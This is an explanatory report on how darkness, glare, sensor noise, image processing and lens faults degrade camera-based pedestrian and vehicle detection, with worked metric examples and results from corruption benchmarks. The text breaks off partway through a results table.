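# How lighting, occlusion and sensor noise affect safety-critical object detection by camera

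## What does a camera-based detector do, and when is it robust?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Nearly all detectors today are neural networks trained on large collections of images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. Cars use detectors to brake for pedestrians, surveillance systems use them to raise alarms, and robots use them to stop when someone comes too close. A camera is cheap and records fine detail, but it depends on light reaching it from the object. At night, against a low sun, or when a parked van hides half of a pedestrian, the image contains less of the information the detector needs, and the detector may miss the person.

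In March 2018, an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in poor light. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) attributes the crash to decision-making that could not cope with realistic perception errors. A surveillance system that misses an intruder raises no alarm, and a robot in a hospital corridor or warehouse aisle keeps moving towards a person it has missed. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for cases where the detector returns an empty result although people are in the picture. In self-driving cars, later stages give no warning either, because the planning software receives no sign that an object is missing (*TRIM*, 2026).

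### From light to a braking command

Light passes through the lens onto the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive pixels. During each exposure, every pixel converts the light it collects into a number, with some random error. These readings form the RAW image. An image signal processor (ISP) then fills in the colours, suppresses noise, adjusts brightness and contrast, and often compresses the result into an ordinary picture. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) separates the scene, the sensor and this rendering step because each can degrade the image in a different way. Weather, lighting and objects that block the view belong to the scene, noise and lens distortion to the sensor, and compression to the rendering step.

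The picture then goes into the neural network. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) built and tested several pedestrian detectors for *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. In these detectors, a first block of layers turns the pixels into features, which are numerical descriptions of edges, textures and shapes at several scales. Smaller blocks, called heads, then estimate where the centre of a pedestrian lies and how tall the person is. The raw output usually contains several overlapping boxes for the same person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group, and a confidence threshold removes boxes that score too low.

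One image is rarely enough to act on, so most systems add a tracker, which links the boxes from frame to frame, estimates how each object moves, and keeps an object on its list when the detector briefly misses it. The list goes to the software that decides whether to brake, stop a machine or sound an alarm. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analysed an automated car whose tracker kept a vehicle on its list until the detector had missed it nine times in a row. That detector used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but the same logic applies to a camera.

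In a robot, the chain can be quite short. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) built one with four steps. A detector finds a person in the image from a single colour camera, a second step converts the person's position in the image into a position on the ground, a tracker smooths that position, and a rule outputs "stop" if the person is closer than, say, half a metre.

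### Counting hits and misses

A predicted box rarely matches the true one exactly, so a test needs a rule for what counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far left overlaps it by 3,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. With a 14-pixel shift, the IoU is 0.48. The KITTI benchmark, a collection of street scenes from Karlsruhe, requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. The first box would therefore pass, while the second would count as both a miss and a false alarm.

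Now suppose ten pedestrians are in view and the detector returns eight boxes, seven of them correct. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, here 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the miss rate is the remaining 30%. There is no sensible "percentage correct" for the whole image because, as *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) explains, there is no useful way to count the times a detector correctly reports nothing.

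All three figures depend on the confidence threshold. The table continues the invented example with a stricter and a looser threshold for the same detector and image.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | False alarms | Pedestrians missed | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 87.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 64% | 90% | 10% |

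Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds two more people but also causes four more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how the detector is used. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop, which may accept false alerts if it catches most shoplifters. In a car, however, a false alarm that triggers hard braking in dense traffic is dangerous.

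Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. In the procedure described in *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025), the evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, computes precision and recall after adding each box, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. In the example, AP is about 0.82 if the false boxes are at ranks 6, 9, 11, 12 and 14. The mean AP over all classes is called mAP. COCO-style evaluations, named after a large benchmark of everyday photographs, also average over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Pedestrian benchmarks often report a log-average miss rate instead, which averages the miss rate over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image.

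However, AP averages over many thresholds, while a car in traffic runs at one. *Zephyron* (2026) points out that precision and recall at that one threshold measure something different from AP. Feifel and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors and looked at pedestrians in clear view within 22 metres, the distance they calculated for an emergency stop from 30 km/h on a slippery road. For each detector, they then found the threshold at which it missed none of these pedestrians, or as few as possible. At these thresholds, even the detector with the fewest "ghost" boxes, which are unrelated to any pedestrian, produced 0.48 per image, or about one every two images. Seven of the 44 detectors missed someone even at a threshold of 0.01. The usual benchmark score did not predict the number of ghosts. The experiment used single images, and a tracker can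 discard a ghost that lasts for one frame, so the effect on the road would be smaller, by an amount the experiment could not measure.

Their study also shows that some misses matter more than others. The standard test subset consisted mostly of small, distant figures, which matter least for braking. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines the critical zone by time as well as distance, covering pedestrians under 20 metres away and less than 1.7 seconds from a collision.

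### What it means to be robust

NIST, the US standards institute, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance in varying circumstances. For detectors, robustness can be defined more narrowly as how little detection worsens under a stated change of conditions. Tamponi and colleagues insist that a robustness claim specify both the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what", and that it include a baseline measured under standard conditions. A claim such as "loses five points of pedestrian recall between daylight and street lighting" is specific enough to check, unlike "robust in bad light".

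This report covers natural changes such as dusk, glare or sensor noise, rather than deliberate attacks, in which someone designs a pattern to make the detector fail.

A detector is robust if its accuracy drops little in difficult conditions, even if that accuracy is low. Suppose detector A finds 90% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, while detector B finds 55% and 52%. B is much more robust, but it is still the worse one to have in a car after dark. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) likewise counts a model that performs badly everywhere as robust, because it is consistent. A high score on difficult images doesn't establish robustness either, since a detector that scores high on clean images often scores high on difficult ones simply because it started higher. *COCO-O* (2023), a benchmark of more than 100 detectors, therefore uses a measure of "effective robustness"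 that corrects for the starting level. For safety, both the drop in accuracy and the accuracy that remains matter, so a report needs to include both.

The choice of metric can also hide a loss, because AP can stay the same while a car misses more pedestrians. Suppose dusk scales down every confidence score in the ten-pedestrian example, so that 0.8 becomes 0.5, and changes nothing else. The ranking of the boxes doesn't change, so AP stays at 0.82. But a car whose threshold remains at 0.5 keeps five boxes, and its miss rate rises from 30% to 50%.

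Much of the performance loss in poor conditions is described as domain shift, a difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in use. The standard example, repeated in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), is a network trained on clean, sunny images that struggles in the rain. The same kinds of pedestrians look different in rain, and the features that separated a coat from a wall in sunlight may be faint or absent. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) classifies such changes in appearance as "covariate shift", as distinct from changes in how often each class occurs or in what the labels mean.

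As Drenkow and colleagues define it, moving a car to a country with different road signs is a distribution shift, but a snowstorm in the city where the developers collected their images is a rare case within the same distribution. Rare cases are dangerous because training minimises the average error. If one pedestrian in a hundred in the training images stands in the dark, a detector could miss every one of those and lose only one percentage point of average recall.

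### Why a miss rate is not an accident rate

A camera delivers many frames a second, and each gives the system another chance to detect a pedestrian, so a miss rate of 30% does not mean that a car hits three pedestrians in ten. If every frame had an independent 30% chance of a miss, the probability of ten misses in a row, or one second without a detection at ten frames a second, would be 0.3 to the tenth power, about 6 in a million.

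The arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, and Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that a detector will tend to make the same error on nearly the same input. A pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road, for example, will be about as hard to detect in the next frame. If the overall miss rate stays at 30% but a miss follows a miss with a probability of 90%, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.3 × 0.9⁹, or about 12%, nearly 20,000 times the figure under independence. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same three pedestrians in ten in every frame, and the miss rate per frame is still 30%.

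The same wrong assumption, that misses are independent, can also cause errors in the tracker. Motro and Ghosh describe a car that a lidar detector followed for some time, lost for three frames and then found again. Before the gap, the tracker put the probability that the car existed at 0.999. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, three in a row lower that estimate to 0.11. A tracker that allows for persistent misses lowers it only to 0.875 and keeps tracking the car.

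Salay and colleagues calculated how missed frames could lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead. They multiply how often the situation arises, how likely a dangerous sequence of misses is when it does, and how likely that sequence is to end in a collision. With an approach at 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the tracker drops the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five further frames without braking make the collision unavoidable in the worst case, so a dangerous sequence has at least fourteen misses. Allowing for sampling error, they put the miss rate per frame at no more than 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. If misses are independent, the chance of fourteen or more during one approach is at most 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Raising the miss rate from 6.7% to 11% thus makes the dangerous sequence about 180 times as likely. They concede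 that independence fails for unusual-looking cars, which the detector is likely to keep missing once it has missed them, and their data came from clear summer days. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later applied the fourteen-frame scenario to a detector that returns two-dimensional boxes.

In a driving simulator, Piazzoni and colleagues removed the vehicle ahead from the list of objects sent to the driving software, varying separately how often it was missing and how long each gap lasted. More frequent detection helped prevent collisions only until the vehicle was detected in about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps mattered far more, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. Short gaps can still be dangerous, however. When the software repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian crossing the road, it could not estimate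 the person's speed, and as the chance of a loss approached one in two, the car did not brake.

One remedy is to count encounters as well as frames. Taiwo and Ekechi did this with recorded video of pedestrians, in which they placed simulated stationary robots. In one scene, with their most accurate method of locating people, the system gave no stop signal in 56.7% of the samples in which a person was too close. It also missed 806 of 1,778 encounters (45%), even though a single stop signal was enough for an encounter to count as detected. Encounters lasted fewer than three samples on average, and if misses were independent, the system would miss only about 18% of three-sample encounters entirely. Misses clustered in consecutive samples would explain the difference, although a large number of very short encounters would also raise the figure. Even this count is generous, because a signal in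 the last instant before contact counts as a success. *Zephyron* therefore asks testers to define a timely detection before they begin.

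## What do darkness, glare and sensor noise do to an image?

A pixel is a small patch of silicon that measures light. Light arrives in packets called photons, and many of the photons that hit the pixel during the exposure knock loose one electron each. The pixel stores these electrons as charge. The electronics convert the charge to a voltage, amplify it and round it to a whole number, which becomes the pixel's value in the RAW image. The European Machine Vision Association's *Standard for Characterization of Image Sensors and Cameras* (2021) describes this process with a few quantities that determine the noise in the image.

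### How noise grows as light fades

Photons arrive at random moments even under a perfectly steady lamp, so two identical exposures give different counts. If an exposure is divided into n very short slots, each with a tiny probability p of yielding an electron, the mean count is np. The variance is np(1 − p), which is practically np because p is so small. The variance therefore equals the mean, and a pixel that collects N electrons on average typically differs from that average by √N. For 10,000 electrons that is 100, or 1%, but for 10 electrons it is about 3, or 32%. This variation is called shot noise, and *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) describes it as unavoidable even for a perfect sensor.

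The camera adds errors of its own. Read noise is the random error the electronics add each time they read a pixel, and its typical size, r electrons, is the same in bright and dark scenes. Dark current consists of electrons freed by heat rather than light. They build up during the exposure and arrive at random, so D of them add a variance of D. Quantisation is the final rounding of the pixel value. The rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step either way, so its variance is one twelfth of the square of the step size, which is usually small enough to ignore.

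Variances of independent errors add up. Leaving out quantisation, the total variance is N + D + r², and the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = N / √(N + D + r²)

The table gives the result for a camera with a read noise of 3 electrons and almost no dark current.

| Signal (electrons) | Total noise (electrons) | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 31 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
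| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

In good light, a hundredfold loss of light costs a factor of ten in SNR. Once read noise dominates, SNR falls in step with the light itself. (Some papers use the square of this ratio, so their figures look much larger.)

The formula treats every pixel's error as independent, but real sensors also produce patterned noise. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) adds a term for banding, faint stripes that appear when the voltage varies between rows of pixels during readout. Heat also degrades the image. In *Automotive 3.0 µm Pixel High Dynamic Range Sensor with LED Flicker Mitigation*, Oh, Velichko and colleagues (2020) tested a sensor meant to work from −40 to +125 °C. Above 80 °C, fixed differences between pixels in their dark signal, rather than random noise, limited image quality in the range where the sensor switches from one reading to another. Manufacturing changes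 cut those differences about 28-fold.

### Why turning up the gain doesn't help much

In the dark, a camera raises its gain (ISO, to photographers), the factor by which it amplifies each reading. This brightens the picture but amplifies the noise by the same factor. At a gain of 16, a signal of 10 electrons with a noise of 4.4 becomes a signal of 160 with a noise of 70, and the SNR is still 2.3. The gain cancels out in EMVA's formula, except for a small effect on rounding.

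Gain can still matter to a detector, because it keeps pixel values in the range the detector was trained on. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, Feng and Zhou (2026) darkened the brighter scenes of a driving dataset in software, adding realistic noise and simulating a camera that could raise its gain by a factor of up to 16. A detector trained on the dataset kept 87% of its AP with 1/8 of the light, 36% with 1/64 and 18% with 1/128. The steep drop came after the gain had reached its limit. Beyond that limit the image gets both noisier and dimmer, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two causes the drop. The experiment also overstates the loss on real roads. AP on the dataset's real night footage was 54% of the well-lit figure, probably because the real camera could lengthen its exposure further and because night streets have lamps.

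In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) measured how detection worsens as each pixel collects fewer electrons. They removed electrons in software from 500 brightly lit images of people, matching the camera's noise. For a detector that reads RAW images, mAP fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons it detected no one. They left the gain unchanged in this test, so the images again became both darker and noisier.

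### Headlights, low sun and dynamic range

A pixel can hold a limited number of electrons. Once it is full, its reading stays at the maximum even if more light arrives. Dynamic range is the ratio between this maximum and the faintest signal that stands out from the noise. Engineers express it in decibels, as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 60 dB means 1,000 to 1 and 120 dB means a million to 1.

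Suppose a pixel holds at most 10,000 electrons, and a pedestrian's dark coat yields 10. Everything more than 1,000 times as bright as the coat comes out the same white, including the headlights beside the pedestrian and the wet road that reflects them. Shortening the exposure to a tenth would recover some of the bright area, but the coat would then yield one electron, with an SNR of 0.3, so no single exposure suits both. Feng and Zhou put the dynamic range of a conventional colour camera at about 60 dB, while *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well* puts the range of a realistic road scene at over 130 dB, or about 3 million to 1.

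Automatic exposure also needs time to adjust. In a computer-generated drive out of a construction tunnel, Feng and Zhou found that the sunlit exit saturated 35% of the pixels and that the exposure recovered about 0.4 seconds later. At the worst moment the detector found none of the three labelled vehicles, though it failed to recognise one of them, a dump truck, in any light.

Sensors for cars narrow the gap by combining several readings. One method adds a second store to each pixel to catch charge that overflows from the first. Oh and colleagues' sensor reached 97 dB this way in one exposure of 16.6 milliseconds, and 120 dB with a second exposure of 0.13 milliseconds. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* reports 120 dB in a single exposure. However, the SNR dips at the brightness where the camera switches from one reading to the next. In a sample picture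 from Oh and colleagues, a dip to an SNR of 10 left a white clock face visibly noisy.

Very short exposures can miss the light from LED lamps, which often flash on and off too fast for people to notice. For example, a tail light that flashes 100 times a second and is on for a tenth of the time shines for 1 millisecond in every 10. An exposure of 0.13 milliseconds catches some of its light only about 11% of the time, so the lamp looks switched off in most frames. An exposure longer than the 10-millisecond cycle always catches a flash, and Iida, Kawamata and colleagues (2023), in *A 3.0 µm Pixels and 1.5 µm Pixels Combined ... Image Sensor*, say that capturing LED flicker usually takes more than 10 milliseconds. But an exposure that long overexposes ordinary pixels in daylight, so their sensor includes pixels that sit behind a grey filter and have a twentieth of the sensitivity of the clear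 ones.

A bright lamp can also spoil parts of the picture that it doesn't saturate. Some of its light bounces between the glass surfaces of the lens and lands elsewhere on the sensor as flare, which appears as coloured spots or a general haze. Haze is harmful even where the picture still looks well exposed, because it adds shot noise. If a coat yields 900 electrons and the wall behind it yields 1,000, the difference of 100 is 2.3 times its noise. If stray light adds 9,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 100, but the noise more than triples, so the difference is only 0.7 times the noise. Subtracting the haze afterwards removes its brightness but not its shot noise.

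In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) measured how flare spots affect detection by adding artificial flare at random positions to street scenes from KITTI. Four detectors that use a single camera lost 27 to 32 points of AP for cars, from a starting level of 86 to 89%. Two detectors that use a pair of cameras lost at most 13 points, but only one camera of the pair had the flare.

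### Longer exposure, more blur

A camera can compensate for a dark scene by collecting light for longer. If light from a coat produces 10 electrons in 10 milliseconds, it produces 30 in 30 milliseconds, and the SNR rises from 2.3 to 4.8. However, the longer exposure also smears anything that moves across the picture.

Movement during an exposure blurs the image. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 15 metres away covers about 67 pixels per metre, so a pedestrian half a metre wide is about 33 pixels wide. A pedestrian walking across the view at 1.5 metres a second moves 100 pixels a second, or 3 pixels during a 30-millisecond exposure, which is enough to soften the outline but not to hide it. The car's own movement can cause more blur. When the car turns at 20 degrees a second, the whole scene moves across the image at about 350 pixels a second, and the same exposure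 blurs everything by roughly 10 pixels, nearly a third of the pedestrian's width.

Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022) call noise and blur "dual corruptions" in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, because changing the exposure to reduce one increases the other. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) includes shadow detail and highlight preservation in the same trade-off, because brightening a short exposure afterwards can amplify its noise and wash out its bright areas.

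Exposure settings measurably affect detection. *Camera Exposure Control for Robust Robot Vision with Noise-Aware Image Quality Assessment* (2019) compared ways of setting exposure and gain, using the same detector for each. Ordinary automatic exposure gave an AP of 44.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and a method that accounts for noise gave 49.6.

It is less clear whether blur explains most misses of moving objects at night. In low light, Feng and Zhou's detector found 43% of medium-sized objects that were nearly still in the picture, but only 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels between frames. They consider this consistent with blur from long exposures. Yet in well-lit frames, where exposures should be shorter, the detector found even fewer of the fast objects (11%, from a sample of only 114). This suggests that something besides blur also makes fast objects hard to detect, perhaps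 because many of them are passing close to the camera and are partly out of view.

### What the image signal processor throws away

The RAW image then goes through the ISP. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) points out that the ISP was designed for human viewers. Several of its steps can't be reversed.

In **demosaicing**, the ISP estimates two of each pixel's three colour values from neighbouring pixels, because each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only one colour. The filters are arranged in blocks of two green, one red and one blue. The estimates go wrong where colour changes within a pixel or two, as it does along the edge of a distant figure.

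**Denoising** smooths out random variation, typically by averaging over neighbouring pixels or successive frames. In dark areas, noise and real detail produce variations of about the same size, so they are hard to tell apart. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ILLRAW* that denoising can remove fine structures in these areas and near overexposed regions.

**Tone mapping** compresses a wide range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary image. A RAW image often has 14 bits, or 16,384 levels. Dividing them evenly would put 64 RAW levels into each final level, and a pedestrian in the darkest 64 would turn black. The usual correction, a power curve known as gamma, spreads those 64 levels over about 20 final ones. This leaves fewer levels for the highlights, so the brightest 8,192 RAW levels are compressed into about 70. More elaborate tone mapping varies the curve across the image,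 which preserves local contrast but breaks the fixed relation between pixel value and light.

**Compression** is the last step. JPEG represents each small block of the image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then stores the fine ones less precisely or drops them, so faint texture is lost first. Before that, the ISP usually also corrects colours and sharpens edges, and sharpening amplifies any remaining noise.

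The evidence is mixed on how much the information an ISP can destroy affects detection. Tone mapping seems to help. In *ISP4ML* (2019), adding it produced the largest single gain over RAW images, 5.8% in accuracy, although the networks classified whole images rather than detecting objects. *AdaptiveISP* (2024), which searches for the processing that best suits a detector, found colour correction, tone mapping and sharpening or blurring useful but denoising not crucial, contrary to earlier research. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), processing methods whose results looked extremely different to the human eye made no significant difference to daytime car detection, as long as the network had trained on images processed in the same way. These studies don't settle what happens at night, when an image can lose much less information before a pedestrian disappears from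 it.

### Dirt, condensation and broken parts

The effects described so far occur in a camera that is working as designed. Ceccarelli and Secci also examined how each part of a car's front camera could fail and how the failure would change the picture. Dirt, scratches, raindrops, ice and condensation affect the lens, and condensation can form when the outside temperature drops sharply. The sensor can develop dead pixels or stripes. The ISP can skip a step, leaving noise or distortion in the picture. Water or an electrical fault can stop the camera altogether. The rest of the car can easily detect a camera that has stopped, but most of the other faults leave it sending pictures that the software treats as normal.

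They simulated many of these faults in software, in 130 versions, and ran six detectors on the altered KITTI images. The table gives the results for the four single-camera detectors, whose AP for cars on clean images was 86 to 89%. Each range runs from the lowest result among the four to the highest.

| Fault | Versions | AP, average over versions | AP, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens | 36 | 84–88% | 74–78% |
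| Scratched or broken lens | 16 | 82–87% | 60–72% |
| Raindrops on the lens | 5 | 67–74% | 21–41% |
| Colour fringes left uncorrected | 4 | 10–31% | 1–14% |

A cracked lens looks alarming but usually lowered detection scores only slightly, because a crack covers a small part of the view. As many as 500 dead pixels lowered scores by at most about 4 points. Colour fringes, which appear because a lens bends each colour by a slightly different amount, alter every edge in the picture and lowered scores severely. Removing the colour brought all four detectors below 10%, even though a person would still recognise every car. None of the detectors had been trained on images with altered colours, so that result may reflect their training more than any real need for colour.

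These figures depend heavily on the overlay pictures that Ceccarelli and Secci chose, as they acknowledge for the raindrops. *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025) added simulated droplets, mud and sun flare to images from a drive in Győr, Hungary, and acknowledges that real contamination may form more complex patterns.

Ceccarelli and Secci also fed faulty images to a self-driving program in a simulator, with 150 drives for each fault. There were 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with striped images, so these two faults made little difference. Blur, strong noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the worst faults. Most collisions happened in turns, while the program could usually still avoid a vehicle straight ahead. With a completely black image, it finished some of the straight routes because it drove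 forward and nothing was in the way.

### Why are neural networks so sensitive to this?

A convolutional network, the most common type in detectors, slides small filters over the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, and many filters in the first layer respond to the difference between neighbours, which is how the network picks up edges. If a coat is 10% darker than the wall behind it, a pixel on the wall might collect 10,000 electrons in daylight and a neighbouring pixel on the coat 9,000. The difference is about 7 times the noise. At night, the counts might be 10 and 9. The difference is then a sixth of the noise, and the filter's output is almost entirely random.

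Averaging helps, but it takes about 330 pairs of pixels to raise that night-time difference to three times the noise. A nearby pedestrian covers thousands of pixels, but a distant one may cover only a few hundred, so small figures should be lost in the noise first. Darkness certainly reduces contrast, but it is less certain how close a trained network comes to the best possible averaging.

Noise also hides fine texture long before it hides the outline of a body. Random pixel noise is equally strong in coarse and fine patterns, but natural images have most of their strength in the coarse and medium ones. A detector that relies on texture would therefore get worse at relatively low noise levels.

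Some evidence suggests that networks rely on fine detail. *Absum* (2019) cites several studies in which convolutional networks were sensitive to fine-grained noise, and one that links this sensitivity to their high accuracy on clean images. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023), an ordinary network became easier to fool as the disturbance contained more fine detail, but those disturbances were deliberate attacks, which are much more effective than random noise of the same strength. The best evidence comes from an intervention in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), which proposed that fine detail makes some filters respond erratically and disrupts the layers that follow. Training the network to produce smoother outputs made it more robust to fine-grained corruptions, and this worked best in the first layer, as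 the explanation predicts.

Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue from theory and experiments that a network's sensitivity to coarse or fine patterns comes from the images it was trained on, so this preference may not be built into the networks. The related idea that networks would be more robust if they relied on shape rather than texture is still a hypothesis (*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, 2025).

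Nearly all of this work used convolutional networks that classify images. Transformers, the other main type, cut the picture into patches and compare every patch with the others. Their first step is also a weighted sum of pixels, so its output carries the same noise. These experiments don't show whether comparing distant patches then averages the noise away or spreads it.

The remaining explanation is domain shift, meaning that noisy, dim or washed-out images differ from the ones the detector was trained on. There is direct evidence for this, since further training changes the results while the camera stays the same. Feng and Zhou took a detector trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on their driving dataset, which is mostly night scenes. In low light its AP rose from 9.0 to 21.3, still far below the 39.7 it reached in good light. On overexposed frames its AP fell from 37.8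 to 23.8, possibly because such frames were rare in the new training images.

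## How far does detection fall when clean images are artificially degraded?

A direct way to measure these losses is to corrupt clean images. A tester runs the detector on images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes, and records the AP. Software then adds noise, blur, fog or another corruption to every image, usually at five levels of severity, and the tester measures AP again at each level. The objects stay in the same places, so the boxes remain valid and any change in AP comes from the corruption. Photographs of a real street by day and by night rarely allow this comparison, because they show different people in different places.

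### Turning 75 scores into one

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) turned this experiment into a standard benchmark. They applied 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, an earlier test for image classification, to three detection datasets. PASCAL VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes contains street scenes. The degraded versions are called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Developers are not supposed to train on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector copes with damage it has never seen.

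Fifteen corruptions at five severities give 75 AP scores for each detector. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is their average:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s AP(c, s)

The index c denotes the corruption and s its severity. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the AP on clean images.

In a smaller invented example with two corruptions at three severities, a detector has an AP of 40 on clean images. Its AP falls to 30, 20 and 10 as noise increases, averaging 20, and to 38, 34 and 30 as fog increases, averaging 34. Its mPC is therefore 27 and its rPC is 27/40, or 67.5%. This average obscures the result in the strongest noise, where the detector keeps only a quarter of its clean AP. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore uses the lowest score among all corruptions at a given severity, which here would be 10 at the highest severity.

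### The losses in 2019

The table shows what Michaelis and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector at the time.

| Test set | AP, clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Results were worst on the street scenes, and Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in them as a reason. Scoring may explain part of the gap with PASCAL, which accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while the other two datasets also average over stricter thresholds.

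Swapping in a stronger backbone, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, raised AP by about as many points on corrupted images as on clean ones, and raised the rPC of Faster R-CNN on COCO-C from 50% to 57%. More elaborate heads raised the clean score but left rPC at about 50%, apparently because these later stages can't repair features that are already damaged.

Michaelis and colleagues also tried to make detectors depend less on texture by repainting each training picture with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. Training only on repainted COCO images raised rPC from 50% to 66%, but AP on clean images fell from 36.3 to 21.5 and mPC from 18.2 to 14.1. The detector was therefore worse on both clean and degraded images, and its rPC rose only because clean AP fell proportionally more than mPC. Training on the original and repainted images together worked better. On Cityscapes-C,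 this raised mPC from 12.2 to 17.2, while clean AP stayed practically the same (36.3).

### Newer detectors still lose about half

Most recent tests use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast detectors popular in robotics and driving research. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) gives COCO-C scores for standard versions of several detectors. YOLOv8s, a small model from 2023, falls from 46.1 to 25.5, an rPC of 55%. YOLOv5s falls from 39.8 to 19.9, an rPC of 50%, and Faster R-CNN keeps 47% of its clean score. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), YOLOv9, v10 and v11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR declined steadily as the corruptions grew stronger. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 61 detectors and finds that accuracy on clean images has improved faster over the years than accuracy under the worst corruption.

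It is less clear whether the choice of YOLO version matters. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) compared versions 5, 8, 9, 10 and 11 on COCO and on their own pictures of workshop tools. They found hardly any difference in robustness between versions, though on COCO larger models held up better than smaller ones. *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*, which simulated droplets, mud and sun flare, ranks YOLOv10 first for precision, while YOLOv12 had slightly better recall in several of the severe cases. That ranking is based on 558 images from one short drive and on boxes with an IoU of at least 0.8. For droplets and mud, "severity" was the probability of applying the effect, so higher levels probably altered more images rather than altering each one more.

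The method used to resize images made a much bigger difference in the robotics experiment. A detector accepts images of a fixed size, so software first shrinks the camera's picture. Ordinary bilinear resizing calculates each new pixel from only the four nearest old ones. Area resizing averages all the old pixels that the new one covers, which cancels much of the noise. On tool images with strong black-and-white speckle, the five YOLO versions scored an mAP of 22 to 29% with bilinear resizing and 75 to 79% with area resizing. The detectors had trained on milder noise of the same kind, so area resizing may help other detectors less. Still, a corruption score evidently depends on the software around the detector as well as the detector itself.

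### Noise and motion blur against brightness

*Performance Evaluation of Visual Object Detection Models of Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Lu, 2025) breaks down the drop in detection by type of object. Lu trained YOLO11x, the largest YOLO11 model, on the KITTI street scenes and then applied seven distortions to them, one at a time. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Distortion | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians |
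|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| Brightness change | 38.3 | 46.0 | 10.9 |
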